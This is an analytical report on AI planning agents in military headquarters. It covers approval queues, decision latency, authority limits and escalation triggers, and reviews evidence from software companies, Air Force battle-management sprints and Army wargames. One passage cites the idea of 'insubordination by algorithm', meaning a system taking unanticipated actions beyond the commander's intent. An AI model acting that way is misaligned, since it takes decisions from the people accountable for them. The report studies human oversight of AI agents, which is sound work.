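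The spectrum is flawed because speed of change is a poor guide to danger. The agent is adapting quickly to events both when it switches a convoy away from a shelled road and when it removes the unit that screens the main effort an hour before the attack. A filter that suppresses the second change would also suppress the first. It would let through the slow draining of the artillery's stock, a few per cent at a time, because that is a low-frequency change.

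Weights are difficult in a different way. Suppose the commander tells the agent to minimize penalty points: 10 for each hour that 2nd Battalion waits, and 100 multiplied by the chance that the guns can't move when they have to. Delaying the battalion by three hours adds 30 points. If the agent puts the chance of stranding the guns at 25%, transferring the fuel adds 25, so it takes the fuel. At 35%, it would leave the fuel alone. The decision depends on the agent's estimate, which may be badly wrong. It also depends on a weight that the commander may have chosen on Monday, before the enemy moved new artillery into range, and that nobody asks him to confirm when the agent uses it on Wednesday night.

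People also seem reluctant to settle such matters beforehand. In Yan's experiment, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until the moment of action. This was partly sensible, because most of the categories mixed necessary actions with excessive ones. A flat "never" on spending, for example, would have blocked the ride to the airport. Commanders would face the same problem with any category that includes both harmless and dangerous actions, such as "reassign a unit", even though they know their business far better than these participants knew the simulated assistant.

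Encoding intent earlier would also not prevent the agent from misreading it, and a misreading in the settings would affect every later decision. *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (Annett and Giordano, 2025), an earlier article on SYNTHComm, uses the term "insubordination by algorithm" for a system doing something unanticipated that exceeds the commander's intent. It also argues that commanders are valuable partly because they can adjust the pace of decisions. Software with preset weights will slow down only in circumstances that somebody foresaw. And if the machine has 70% of the control and an officer has 30%, it is unclear who decided to send the trucks, which also matters for legal responsibility.

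SYNTHComm remains a proposal, and neither article reports a test of it. The Breaking Defense article defines S(f) as the system's actual behaviour in the text but as "supervisory constraints" in the diagram caption. The constraints are the most practical part, and a brigade can already write them as authority boundaries and escalation triggers without using a spectrum.

A brigade can partly answer the objection about timing by asking for human decisions earlier in the planning. On Wednesday morning the commander could approve the agent's sources and assumptions, and the order in which units should go short. People may take this kind of review more seriously than individual requests. According to Hyrax, users approve 97% of Anthropic's individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. Some of those rejections may just be a convenient way to revise a plan,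 but that is also a decision. The commander would still have to approve the transfer of the artillery's fuel that evening, because nobody knew on Wednesday morning that the road would close.

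## How agents without set limits can slow a headquarters

AI agents may slow a headquarters down if nobody has settled what they can do without approval. An agent can finish an hour's staff work in a minute, but it can also write far more requests in an hour than the staff section it assists, and each one takes time to answer. When a request about the artillery's fuel goes to the operations officer, for example, the trucks stay parked until the officer answers. Whether agents slow the headquarters depends on what was taking up its time before it used them.

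### The parts of decision latency

Decision latency has four parts. Preparation is the time it takes to notice the problem, collect the facts and draft a proposal. Waiting is the time before the reviewer gets to the proposal, and review is the time she spends on it. Rework is all the time that follows if she sends it back.

Agents are good at preparation. According to a Modern War Institute article on AI in Army planning, commanders and planners think aloud, and someone then spends hours turning their words into an operation order, a timeline and tasks for each unit. The AI system in the article worked from a transcript of the plans officer's spoken explanation.

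Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) project larger time savings in *Beyond Targeting*, the CSET study of ammunition resupply and air planning. Keeping the guns supplied means forecasting demand, collecting stock reports, writing the order and planning the deliveries. They argue that software with current data could keep a draft order ready at all times and generate a delivery plan in minutes. Assigning aircraft and crews to missions now takes 12 to 18 hours of the 72-hour air planning cycle. They expect software to produce the assignments in minutes, but think the step might still take a few hours because people have to review and revise them.

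These are projections for software that doesn't exist yet, so they are weak evidence of how much time a headquarters would save. They are more useful for showing what work would remain if preparation took almost no time, since nearly all of those few hours would be review and rework. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that leaders who see AI speed up some steps may underestimate how long people need to make the judgements that other steps require.

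Agents can shorten or lengthen the other three parts. A request that starts with the main doubt is quicker to review, and an agent can redo a rejected plan in a minute. But more requests mean more waiting, unfamiliar plans take longer to review, and plans that don't fit together have to be reworked. Waiting needs the closest attention because it can grow suddenly.

### A queue with one reviewer

Suppose that one officer must approve every request, and that a review takes her five minutes on average, so she can clear 12 an hour. The simplest model of her queue assumes that requests arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady average rate. Review times also vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). She takes requests in order of arrival, never takes a break and never speeds up or slows down, and nobody withdraws a request. If λ requests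 arrive per hour, the average time that each spends in the queue and under review is

**1 ÷ (12 − λ) hours**

A human staff that sends her 4 requests an hour waits 7.5 minutes for each answer. If the staff also needs 60 minutes to prepare a request, the total is 67.5 minutes. The table compares these times, in minutes, with those for agents that prepare a request in one minute.

| Who prepares the requests | Requests reaching the reviewer per hour | Preparation | Waiting | Review | Total |
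|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 | 60 | 2.5 | 5 | 67.5 |
| Agents, with approval for everything | 11 | 1 | 55 | 5 | 61 |
| Agents, slightly busier | 11.5 | 1 | 115 | 5 | 121 |
| Agents at 11.5 an hour, with approval for 30% | 3.45 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

At 11 requests an hour, the agents save 59 minutes of preparation but add 52.5 minutes of waiting. At 11.5 an hour, the time in the queue and under review doubles, because the reviewer is busy 96% of the time and can hardly catch up after a burst. Above 12 an hour she never catches up, and the formula no longer applies. At 15 an hour the backlog grows by three requests an hour, so after an eight-hour shift 24 requests are waiting, which is two hours' work.

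Agents therefore slow a headquarters only when the rate of requests is near or above the reviewer's capacity. In this example the break-even point is about 11.1 requests an hour, which keeps her busy 92% of the time. At 8 an hour, the agents' requests take 16 minutes in total, about a quarter of the time the staff needed, even without set limits.

Even at 11 an hour, the headquarters makes nearly three times as many decisions as before, and each takes slightly less time. That is useful if it needed the extra decisions, but the gain is small if seven of the eleven are minor adjustments that no officer would have bothered to propose.

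Real requests come in bursts, especially when the fighting starts, so waits would be longer than the formula predicts and agents would do worse than it suggests. But the long average waits near capacity take a long time to build up, so over short periods agents would do better. If the reviewer starts with no backlog and 11.5 requests arrive per hour, a request arriving after three hours would take only about half an hour, and the average would take days to reach two hours. A short surge is therefore much less harmful than a week of steady overload.

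The least realistic assumption is that the person approving requests never speeds up. If she starts approving them without a proper check, the queue stays short, and a headquarters can be badly overloaded without any visible delay.

Limits help less if the requests that still need approval are the hardest, because letting the agent handle 70% of its proposals alone may then remove much less than 70% of the reviewer's work. In the table, each request that needs approval takes five minutes. If each took ten minutes, the total would rise from 8 minutes to about 24. At fourteen minutes each, it would be about 73 minutes, which is longer than the human staff needed.

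Adding a second reviewer could also reduce delays, even without limits. At 11.5 requests an hour, the total time would be about 7.5 minutes. This works if both reviewers have authority over every request and each knows what the other has approved. There may be no second person to ask when a decision belongs to the commander.

### Plans that don't fit together

The queue calculation treats each request as separate and sound, but some of the worst delays come from requests that are linked or flawed. Richard and colleagues illustrate this with their planning agent, whose supply, strike and intelligence collection subagents each return a plan that is valid by itself. However, the plans may be based on different timelines or different positions for the same units.

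In the brigade, the supply agent might assume that the attack starts at 0600 and plan to deliver the artillery's ammunition by 0500. The strike agent, working from an older draft, might plan for the guns to open fire at 0430. The collection agent might expect the firing to begin at 0530 and schedule a drone to arrive then to watch the shells land. A specialist who checks any one of these plans will find nothing wrong with it, but when the plans are combined, the guns have too little ammunition and the drone arrives an hour late.

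Staff officers used to catch such mismatches when they talked to one another. Richard and colleagues point out that this checking disappears when the orchestrator takes over the coordination.

Suppose that each of the three agents has a 90% chance of using the current timeline, and that their errors are independent. All three will then use it about 73% of the time. If the reviewer notices every mismatch, she sends back 27% of the combined plans, and the corrected versions rejoin the queue with the same chance of a mismatch. At 8 new plans an hour, these returns raise the average time in the queue and under review from 15 minutes to about 80, which makes the agents slower than the staff were.

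Much of this is easy to prevent. The staff can keep one numbered list of planning assumptions, such as the start time and the position of each unit, and require every agent to state which version it used. Ordinary software can then refuse to combine plans with different version numbers.

Human staffs contradict one another too, which weakens the case against agents. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air planners at different commands who keep copies of the same target list in spreadsheets and slides. The copies stop matching, and someone with an old copy may plan to strike a place that is now on the no-strike list. Agents that all read from one current set of data would avoid many such errors, so they might cause less rework than a staff with spreadsheets. But they could still make conflicting assumptions about things nobody has decided yet, such as what happens if the attack is delayed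 by a day.

### Different plans from the same inputs

An agent can also produce two different plans from the same inputs. Each of its steps depends on the one before, so a small early difference grows over a long planning cycle. Richard and colleagues give the example of two staffs who put the same problem to the same system and get different options, although neither has made a mistake. The time the system takes also varies, which makes it hard to say when a plan will be ready.

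Suppose a brigade and the division above it both use the agent to plan Thursday's supplies. One plan sends the fuel by the northern road and the other by the southern. Both would work, but the military police can only guard one road, so officers have to meet and choose. Similarly, an officer who reruns the agent to check its plan may get a third plan instead of a confirmation.

Two human staffs would also disagree, but a second human plan takes another day's work, so few headquarters have to deal with one. When the agent can produce a new plan in a minute, somebody has to decide when to stop asking for them. The brigade can run the agent ten times on an old problem to learn how much its plans vary. The variation hardly matters if the plans differ only in the order of the trucks, but if they use different roads, the staff should adopt one run as the official plan and keep it unless the facts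 change.

### Repeated replanning

Facts do change, and an agent that replans whenever they do can keep its reviewer from ever finishing. Suppose that a proper review of a whole plan takes 20 minutes, and that each new version forces her to start again. If new versions arrive at random, the average time until she completes a review is

(e^(uT) − 1) ÷ u

where T is the length of the review and u is the rate of new versions. With one new version an hour, she needs about 24 minutes on average. With one every 15 minutes she needs 42, and with one every 5 minutes she needs almost four and a half hours. Every new version may be slightly better than the last, and the headquarters still has no approved plan.

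Air planners lock the target list 36 hours before the aircraft fly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall that this frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when newly urgent targets had to wait three or four days. They argue that software could work through the consequences of a late change quickly enough to make the schedule more flexible. Even then, crews would have to study their new mission, and ground staff might have to load different weapons.

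A brigade could lock its plans for a much shorter time. For example, it could freeze the supply plan for two hours at a time and allow an earlier change only if an escalation trigger fires, such as a battalion falling below a day's fuel. The reviewer should also see what has changed since the version she last read. If three of the forty convoys are different, she can check those three instead of rereading the whole plan.

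### Requests without an owner, and plans without an author

A request can be delayed even when every reviewer is free if nobody has been assigned to decide it. Suppose the agent wants to use the support battalion's trucks to carry the engineers' bridge sections along a road that the operations staff control. Three offices have an interest, and no order specifies which of them decides. If the agent asks all three at once, each may assume that another will answer. If it asks one after another and each takes 20 minutes, the request takes an hour. An officer would probably have phoned around before drafting the request, and dropped the idea if nobody could approve it.

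In open-source software, unclear ownership seems to speed changes up instead. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 67.5% of the changes people made with AI came from contributors who didn't own the code. Most changes made with AI closed without any explicit review, and those from people with little ownership went through faster than those from core members. The danger there is that nobody checks the work. A headquarters with a lax approval rule would have the same problem, while a strict rule would cause delays.

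Agents can also slow a review by drafting plans that nobody in the room can explain. When a captain has drafted a movement plan, the reviewer can ask him why the fuel trucks go last, and he can tell her that the bridge needs repairs first. If an agent drafted the plan overnight, the other officers know no more than she does. One of them has to reconstruct the reasoning from the agent's records or ask the agent for an explanation, which may be wrong.

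The answer may be to have a human write the plan. In the Modern War Institute article, the plans officer had already worked out the plan and explained it aloud, and the AI system only turned it into an order. He could recognise a mistake at once because he knew what he had meant. This saves less time initially than handing the whole plan to an agent, but less of the saving is likely to be lost in review.

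### Evidence from software companies

Programmers have worked with agents on a large scale for longer than military staffs have, and their work includes a step much like sign-off. A colleague reviews each set of changes, called a pull request, before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed with the help of AI. To remove general trends, the study compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

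The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

He and colleagues also split the time for each request into stages that nearly match the parts of decision latency. They compared AI-written requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the writing stage was about 3% shorter for AI-written requests, but the wait for a first human review was about 15% longer, and the time from that review to completion was about 20% longer. The number of review rounds hardly changed, so the extra time doesn't seem to come from rework.

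As a queue formed at the company through 2025, the time within which nine out of ten requests were finished rose to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026 as the queue eased. For requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer, this time peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company recovered its speed by sending fewer requests through that kind of review. The share of requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

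This is good evidence that review becomes the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that agents slowed the company down. Each active developer completed 44 requests a month, up from 21. The researchers' more cautious estimate, which removes effects common to everyone in the same month, is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The share of changes that programmers later reversed didn't rise, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures of quality are coarse and would miss many defects.

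The size of AI's effect in the study is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using it. The company decided which requests to label as AI-written, and these requests may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The company was also a favourable case because it paid for as much AI use as its staff wanted and had many new projects.

A headquarters would find it harder to clear the queue in the same way. The company could let changes through without a human because programmers can usually reverse a bad one, but a brigade can't undo an order that has sent a convoy into a minefield. The company also took several months to reorganise its reviews after the overload began. A brigade that waits until the middle of an attack to decide which approvals to drop will probably choose badly.

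Other research on software has mixed findings on review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code, whereas the number of rounds stayed flat at He and colleagues' company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI software from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI, and the typical rate for AI-written changes was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Where nobody enforces review, overload apparently leads some people to skip it instead of waiting.

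One remedy is to have AI review the work of AI, and the company's recovery depended on it. But in the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review didn't report less difficulty keeping up. This may be because the most overloaded teams adopted it first, so the result doesn't prove that AI review fails.

### More work, little more output

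Doubling the number of pull requests is useful only if customers eventually get better software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra work reaches customers. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when AI use was less widespread. With all the tools combined, including agents that work unattended, the number of saved changes rose by 180%, the number of projects each developer worked on by 50%, and the number of finished releases by only 30%.

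Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to "weak links", stages where people still work at their old speed. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it, which means that one cannot easily replace the other. If a stage depended equally on both, even an unlimited supply of AI output would raise what the stage produces by only 26%, because the human effort would limit it. For a headquarters, this suggests that buying a faster planning agent will do little once the commander's attention is the scarce input.

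The researchers inferred the bottleneck from the pattern of results, however, and didn't observe it directly. Developers may also have had few ideas worth releasing. The researchers had little information about quality and none about software that companies write for their own use, and they caution that the figures may not carry over to other fields. Most importantly, releases still rose by 30%, though activity rose much more.

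Nobody seems to have published measurements of how agents change waiting, review or rework in a working military headquarters, though classified measurements may exist. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that the true effect of generative AI on military thinking and decision-making is unexplored. Richard and colleagues' planning agents are invented examples, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco offer projections. Exercises have produced some timings, but only from short events under controlled conditions.

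A headquarters could collect the figures itself fairly easily. Its software would have to record when the agent detected the problem, when it sent the request, when the reviewer opened it, when she answered and when the order took effect. The software should keep a single record for each decision, covering every version of the request, or rework will look like a series of quick approvals.

### Are approvals themselves the delay?

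Some critics blame slow decisions on the approvals and the staff system around them. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the roughly 200-year-old American staff model too slow for modern war. It claims that AI cuts decision times from days to minutes. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the decision cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision, however quickly software does everything else.

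In the queue example, reducing the share of proposals that need approval from 100% to 30% cuts the total time from 121 minutes to 8. The critics are right that the remaining approvals still take time, but abolishing them would save only seven more minutes, bringing the total to one.

Seven minutes can matter a great deal in cyber defence, the article's main example, because attackers now exploit some newly disclosed flaws within a day and may soon need less than an hour. They matter much less to a convoy that takes half an hour to load and two hours to arrive. The article excludes most planning and logistics from its argument, on the grounds that people add real value there.

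Skipping a review can also lose more time than it saves. Suppose that one in ten of the actions that now need approval would be wrong, and that each mistake takes three hours to undo. Without review, mistakes would add 18 minutes per action on average. A reviewer who catches half of them saves an average of 9 minutes per action and spends 7 minutes on the review. This is the escalation rule with everything measured in time, and it can favor skipping the review for actions that are rarely wrong or easy to reverse.

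The article's better argument is that reviewers who approve whatever they receive add delay without adding safety, which the article calls "the worst of both options". It recommends either slowing or narrowing the system until people can really review its output, or admitting that the system decides for itself and designing the controls accordingly. Both recommendations give a headquarters reason to stop asking for approvals that nobody has time to consider.

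An authority boundary lets an agent do part of the work without asking for approval. The headquarters with the two-hour delay had no boundary, so every proposal went to the same desk. A badly drawn boundary can cause the same delay. If a nervous commander marks every convoy "ask first", the queue will be as long as if he had set no limits, and critics will be right to complain.

The share of time that the reviewer is busy is a good warning sign of delays. In the example, a request spends 25 minutes in the queue and under review when she is busy 80% of the time, and 50 minutes when she is busy 90%. The brigade should estimate this share for the worst hours of the operation, because almost any set of limits will seem workable on an ordinary day. If the estimate is above 80%, the commander can let the agent make more of the reversible decisions alone or give a second officer authority to approve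 requests.

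## What exercises and wargames show about speed and quality

American forces have tried AI planning tools in several short experiments since 2025, and whenever they measured speed, the tools drafted plans much faster than people did. In the queue calculation, however, most of the delay came after drafting, while requests waited for approval. An experiment that times only the drafting can't detect that delay. Most of the tools were also simpler than the brigade's agent, because they offered options but couldn't issue orders.

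### The first two Nellis sprints

The best-known figures come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, a series of two-week events run by a squadron from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Software developers build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to tasks during an operation. The battle managers try the tools in simulated combat.

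According to Joint Base San Antonio, four companies and an Air Force coding team joined American and Canadian battle managers for the first sprint in April 2025. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the Air Force later claimed AI had made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

The second sprint, in July, was about choosing an aircraft and a weapon for each target. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, developers watched crews work without AI and built tools to suit them, and then human-only teams competed with teams that had the tools. DefenseScoop reports that each tool had to produce a ranked list of available weapons or other means for a battle manager to choose from, and that the developers tested their code in 45-minute simulations.

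The software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the operators generated three in about 16 minutes, so the software was about 400 times as fast per plan. But Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who helped lead the programme, said that not all of its plans were viable. One kind of error was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. Such a plan looks normal, so a reviewer will notice the mistake only if she knows which sensor the weapon uses and that the target is under cloud.

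The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* gives a more favorable account, reporting that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true, since the human crews presumably made mistakes too. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and the Air Force calculated that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. However, a headquarters using the tool would have had to find the fault before it could benefit from the adjustment.

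Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, a battle manager would need more than 100 hours to look at one tool's output. In practice she would read the top of the ranked list, so the ranking would determine which options she considered.

### The 97% result

In the third sprint, in September 2025, teams faced broader problems. They had to plan an airstrike, move aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal or protect a drifting warship. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied the tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain.

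*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by its public affairs writer Deb Henley, reports that AI systems generated courses of action in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. Henley also describes the machines as "up to 90%" faster, which would mean almost two minutes instead of less than one. The two figures may come from different tools or tasks. Either is much faster than 19 minutes, but the difference suggests that they don't describe a single, clearly defined measurement.

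War on the Rocks describes viability as essentially whether a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. Henley doesn't say who judged viability, how many plans they scored, or whether they knew which plans came from software. That last point could matter a great deal, because a judge who knows a machine wrote a plan may look harder for faults or be impressed by how complete it looks.

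The 97% is also the score of the best of up to seven tools, while the 48% describes human performance in general. If all seven tools were no better than the people, and judges scored 30 independent plans from each, the best tool would score about 60% on average by luck alone. Luck therefore can't explain the 97%. But Henley gives no scores for the other tools, and a headquarters that bought one of them might get something closer to the 70% of the second sprint. Even at 97%, a batch of ten plans has about a one in four chance of including a bad one, if errors are independent. At 70%, it would include three bad ones on average.

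Col. John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave Breaking Defense other reasons for caution. *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the company behind the 97% had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative documents so that its software could use them. The drafting time excludes that work. If the preparation took 40 hours and each plan saved 18 minutes, it would take about 130 plans to recover the time. That is worthwhile if the data stay the same, but less so for a brigade whose fourth battalion reports by radio and whose stock tables change format whenever a new unit joins.

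The people were also at a disadvantage. The organisers deliberately put them under pressure and gave them an hour to solve unfamiliar problems that went well beyond air operations. One of them, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and figures beforehand, but the people often forgot or misremembered them. The software was new to the scenario too, so the comparison is reasonable for a staff facing a sudden crisis with unfamiliar equipment. An officer who has supplied the same brigade for a year would probably do much better than 48% on its usual problems.

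Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs, but software can get every fact right and still choose the wrong weapon for the weather. The third sprint wasn't a demanding test of that weakness because its simulation couldn't fully include weather. The organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand instead.

First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Nobody has said how long it takes to finish the other 20%, though that time matters more to a headquarters than the 80% figure. Drafting courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force's planning framework requires for an executable plan. If every step took equally long, instant drafting would shorten the whole process by about 8%. Ohlund expects other software to speed up the remaining steps,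 but he said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### What a staff did with a bad plan

The Army War College's wargames produced hardly any numbers, but the organisers watched what people did with a machine's plan once they had it. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a game about the Pacific, held on 18 July 2025 during a course for the staffs of theatre armies, the headquarters that manage the US Army's forces across a region. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network.

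The organisers had at first discouraged the team from using Donovan because of lessons from earlier experiments. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. The plan it produced ignored limits on resources but seemed valid, and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into the game, the players realised that they didn't have the resources to carry it out. Even then, one of them defended it, saying "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

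Wilcox and Metcalf blame automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first proposal one sees. Both explanations fit the story, though a team can also become attached to a bad plan that its own colonel proposed. They call their evidence anecdotal. It covers one team and one plan, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

It also does not show that Donovan wasted time overall. If a mistake like this wastes half an hour, and a tool saves 18 minutes per plan as at Nellis, the tool saves time as long as fewer than 60% of its plans contain such a mistake. The greater danger is that a staff discovers the shortage only after the commander has issued the order and the trucks have left.

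A second exercise, on 1 July, showed a different problem. Students training as Army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. None of their proposals dealt with Taiwan, and Donovan didn't raise it either. The exercise's lead facilitator noticed the gap. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't make inferences about situations without precedent. One exercise is far too little evidence for this, especially as the students also missed Taiwan and nobody had mentioned it to the software. The exercise better supports a more modest lesson, that an agent and its reviewer can overlook the same thing when both work from the same briefing.

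Donovan also had trouble with basic logistics arithmetic. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a week-long, secret-level wargame in May 2025 in which Donovan guessed movement times instead of calculating them. It couldn't reason reliably about geography, and it didn't remember earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory. These findings apply to a 2024 model without the right tools. An agent that can call a route calculator doesn't need to guess a convoy's travel time, although somebody still has to check that it used the calculator.

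Perhaps more worrying, the programme that paid for Donovan's licences could not fund repairs, so the faults the wargamers identified stayed in the product.

Results were more favourable in a wargame at the Army's Command and General Staff College in November 2025. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that AI increased the planners' output and helped novices apply doctrine in more depth. Novices may gain the most from this help, but they are also the least able to notice when a plan calls for an infrared weapon under cloud. The same article says the Nellis sprints cut wargame adjudication from hours to minutes, whereas the Air Force describes planning time falling from minutes to seconds. This difference is a good reason to check the original account before quoting any of these figures.

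### Staffs that AI models judged

For its report on agentic warfare, CSIS compared three designs for a staff built around AI agents. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, describe them as follows:

- In the **Networked Staff**, each section, such as intelligence or logistics, keeps a small team with its own agent. The agents exchange results, and people review these before they reach the commander.
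- In the **Relational Staff**, competing groups of agents each run a complete planning cycle within seconds. A person, probably the commander, chooses between their plans.
- In the **Adaptive Staff**, a small human team works through planning agents. Other agents then adjust the plans as readiness, supplies and the enemy change, and send their results back.

The researchers tested the designs against three Chinese operations: a blockade, a campaign of missile strikes and a landing. They held three workshops with experienced officers and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to evaluate how each staff would perform. All three models ranked the Adaptive Staff first. Jensen wrote in American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* that the Adaptive Staff outperformed the alternatives in each case.

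"Outperformed" is a strong word for a result based on models' opinions about how a staff would do, which is very different from having a staff of officers and agents plan against an opponent. Agreement between the three models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were trained on much of the same text. They may also have favoured the design whose description emphasises feedback and adaptation, since military writers usually praise both. The researchers could check this by giving the designs neutral names and descriptions and asking the models again.

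The claim that AI shortens decisions "from days to minutes" is part of the report's rationale for the study, not a measured result. CSIS discloses that the Pentagon's digital and AI office supported the work and that Strohmeyer works for Scale AI. Neither fact makes the designs bad, and the report calls for a long campaign of experiments to compare them.

The three designs put human review in different places, so this study comes closer than the other military studies to comparing authority limits. Jensen and Strohmeyer say that expert review in the Networked Staff "could slow data flows". But the designs also differ in the number of people, how the agents are arranged and how plans develop, so if real staffs tried all three and the Networked Staff was the slowest, nobody could tell whether review was the cause.

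### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most quoted figure about AI in headquarters comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people there used the Maven Smart System in 2022 to do targeting work that had needed 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps took about two years to reach that result, as its first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, hadn't gone especially well.

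This compares two organisations 19 years apart, and sensors, networks and weapons also changed a lot in between. If those changes alone would have reduced the team from 2,000 to 200, Maven would account for a tenfold saving, which is still remarkable but much less than a hundredfold. The figure also doesn't show how long the targeting took from start to finish, how good the targets were, or how much checking the 20 people did. Wilcox and Pfaff point out that the Army hasn't yet changed its doctrine or its other headquarters' fire support staffs to reflect the saving.

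Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco believe that similar savings are possible in ammunition resupply. Maven already holds the planned targets, which a staff can use to forecast how much ammunition the guns will need. The staff must then find out how much ammunition the guns have, but the status reports are known for being incomplete and inaccurate. The Army is working on digital reports to replace them. Maven would also need data on where the stocks and trucks are, and which roads are open and safe, before it could draft orders and plan deliveries. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that delivery companies already solve the scheduling problem every day, although they don't do so under attack.

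They project that assigning aircraft and crews in three hours instead of 12 to 18 would shorten the 72-hour air planning cycle by 13% to 21%, if every hour saved on that step takes an hour off the whole cycle. To save much more time, the headquarters would also have to develop targets and write orders faster, and they think software could help with both. They don't expect software to choose weapons and plan the details of each mission reliably, because that still requires experienced people.

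The best measured result from real logistics is still the time US Transportation Command saved on its commander's daily summary, but that figure doesn't show whether he reroutes a late aircraft any sooner.

### An experiment that would isolate the limits

| Trial | What it measured | Did it vary authority limits? | Did anyone trace errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nellis, July 2025 | Drafting time and validity | No | Partly, to missing factors such as the weather |
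| Nellis, September 2025 | Drafting time and viability | No | Partly, to people forgetting the briefing |
| Army War College, July 2025 | Little; observers described events | Only the moment when the team could start using AI | Yes, for one plan |
| CSIS | AI models' scores for each staff design | Only along with everything else | No |
| Maven comparison | Number of people | No | No |

None of these trials reports the time to an authorised order, so none can be used to test the claim that agents without set limits slow a headquarters down. Two experiments outside the armed forces did vary what AI could do without asking permission: the supply-chain game of Trumpler and colleagues, which had no real reviewer, and Yan's comparison of permission rules.

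An exercise to settle the question would change only the limits. A brigade staff could play with the same agent, data and number of officers under three arrangements: approval for every action, a written table of what the agent may do alone, and no stated limits. The third is essential because nobody knows what officers do without stated limits. They might approve everything carefully, stop looking, or argue about who should decide. A run without the agent would show whether it helps under any of the arrangements.

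Staffs vary in skill, so each one should play under every arrangement, with the order varied between staffs and a different scenario of similar difficulty each time. Writing the table would make officers think about the operation, which could improve their decisions even if the agent ignored the table. Before the runs without a table, the staffs should therefore discuss the plan for as long as they would have spent writing one.

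The organisers should vary the workload as well. With one reviewer who needs five minutes per request, the queue calculation predicts that requiring approval for only 30% of proposals saves about two minutes per request when the agent makes 4 proposals an hour. At 11 an hour, it saves about 53 minutes once the queue has built up. If the limits saved as much time at the lower rate, the queue couldn't be the main reason for the saving. An exercise that lasts only a few hours should begin with requests already waiting, or it will end before the backlog builds up.

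The organisers should measure the time from introducing an event, such as a bridge closing, to an authorised order taking effect. If they measured only speed, a staff that approved everything at once would score best. They should also plant errors in the data and in the agent's proposals, and record who had a chance to stop each error and whether it reached an order. Umpires who don't know which arrangement a staff is using could then count the sound orders that took effect in time. Long queues and careless approval would both lower that count.

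Suppose the time difference between two arrangements varies from one staff to another with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The organisers would need about 16 staffs, each playing under both arrangements, for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 15 minutes. Recording hundreds of decisions by one staff would not make up for having too few staffs, because all those decisions would depend on the same few reviewers.

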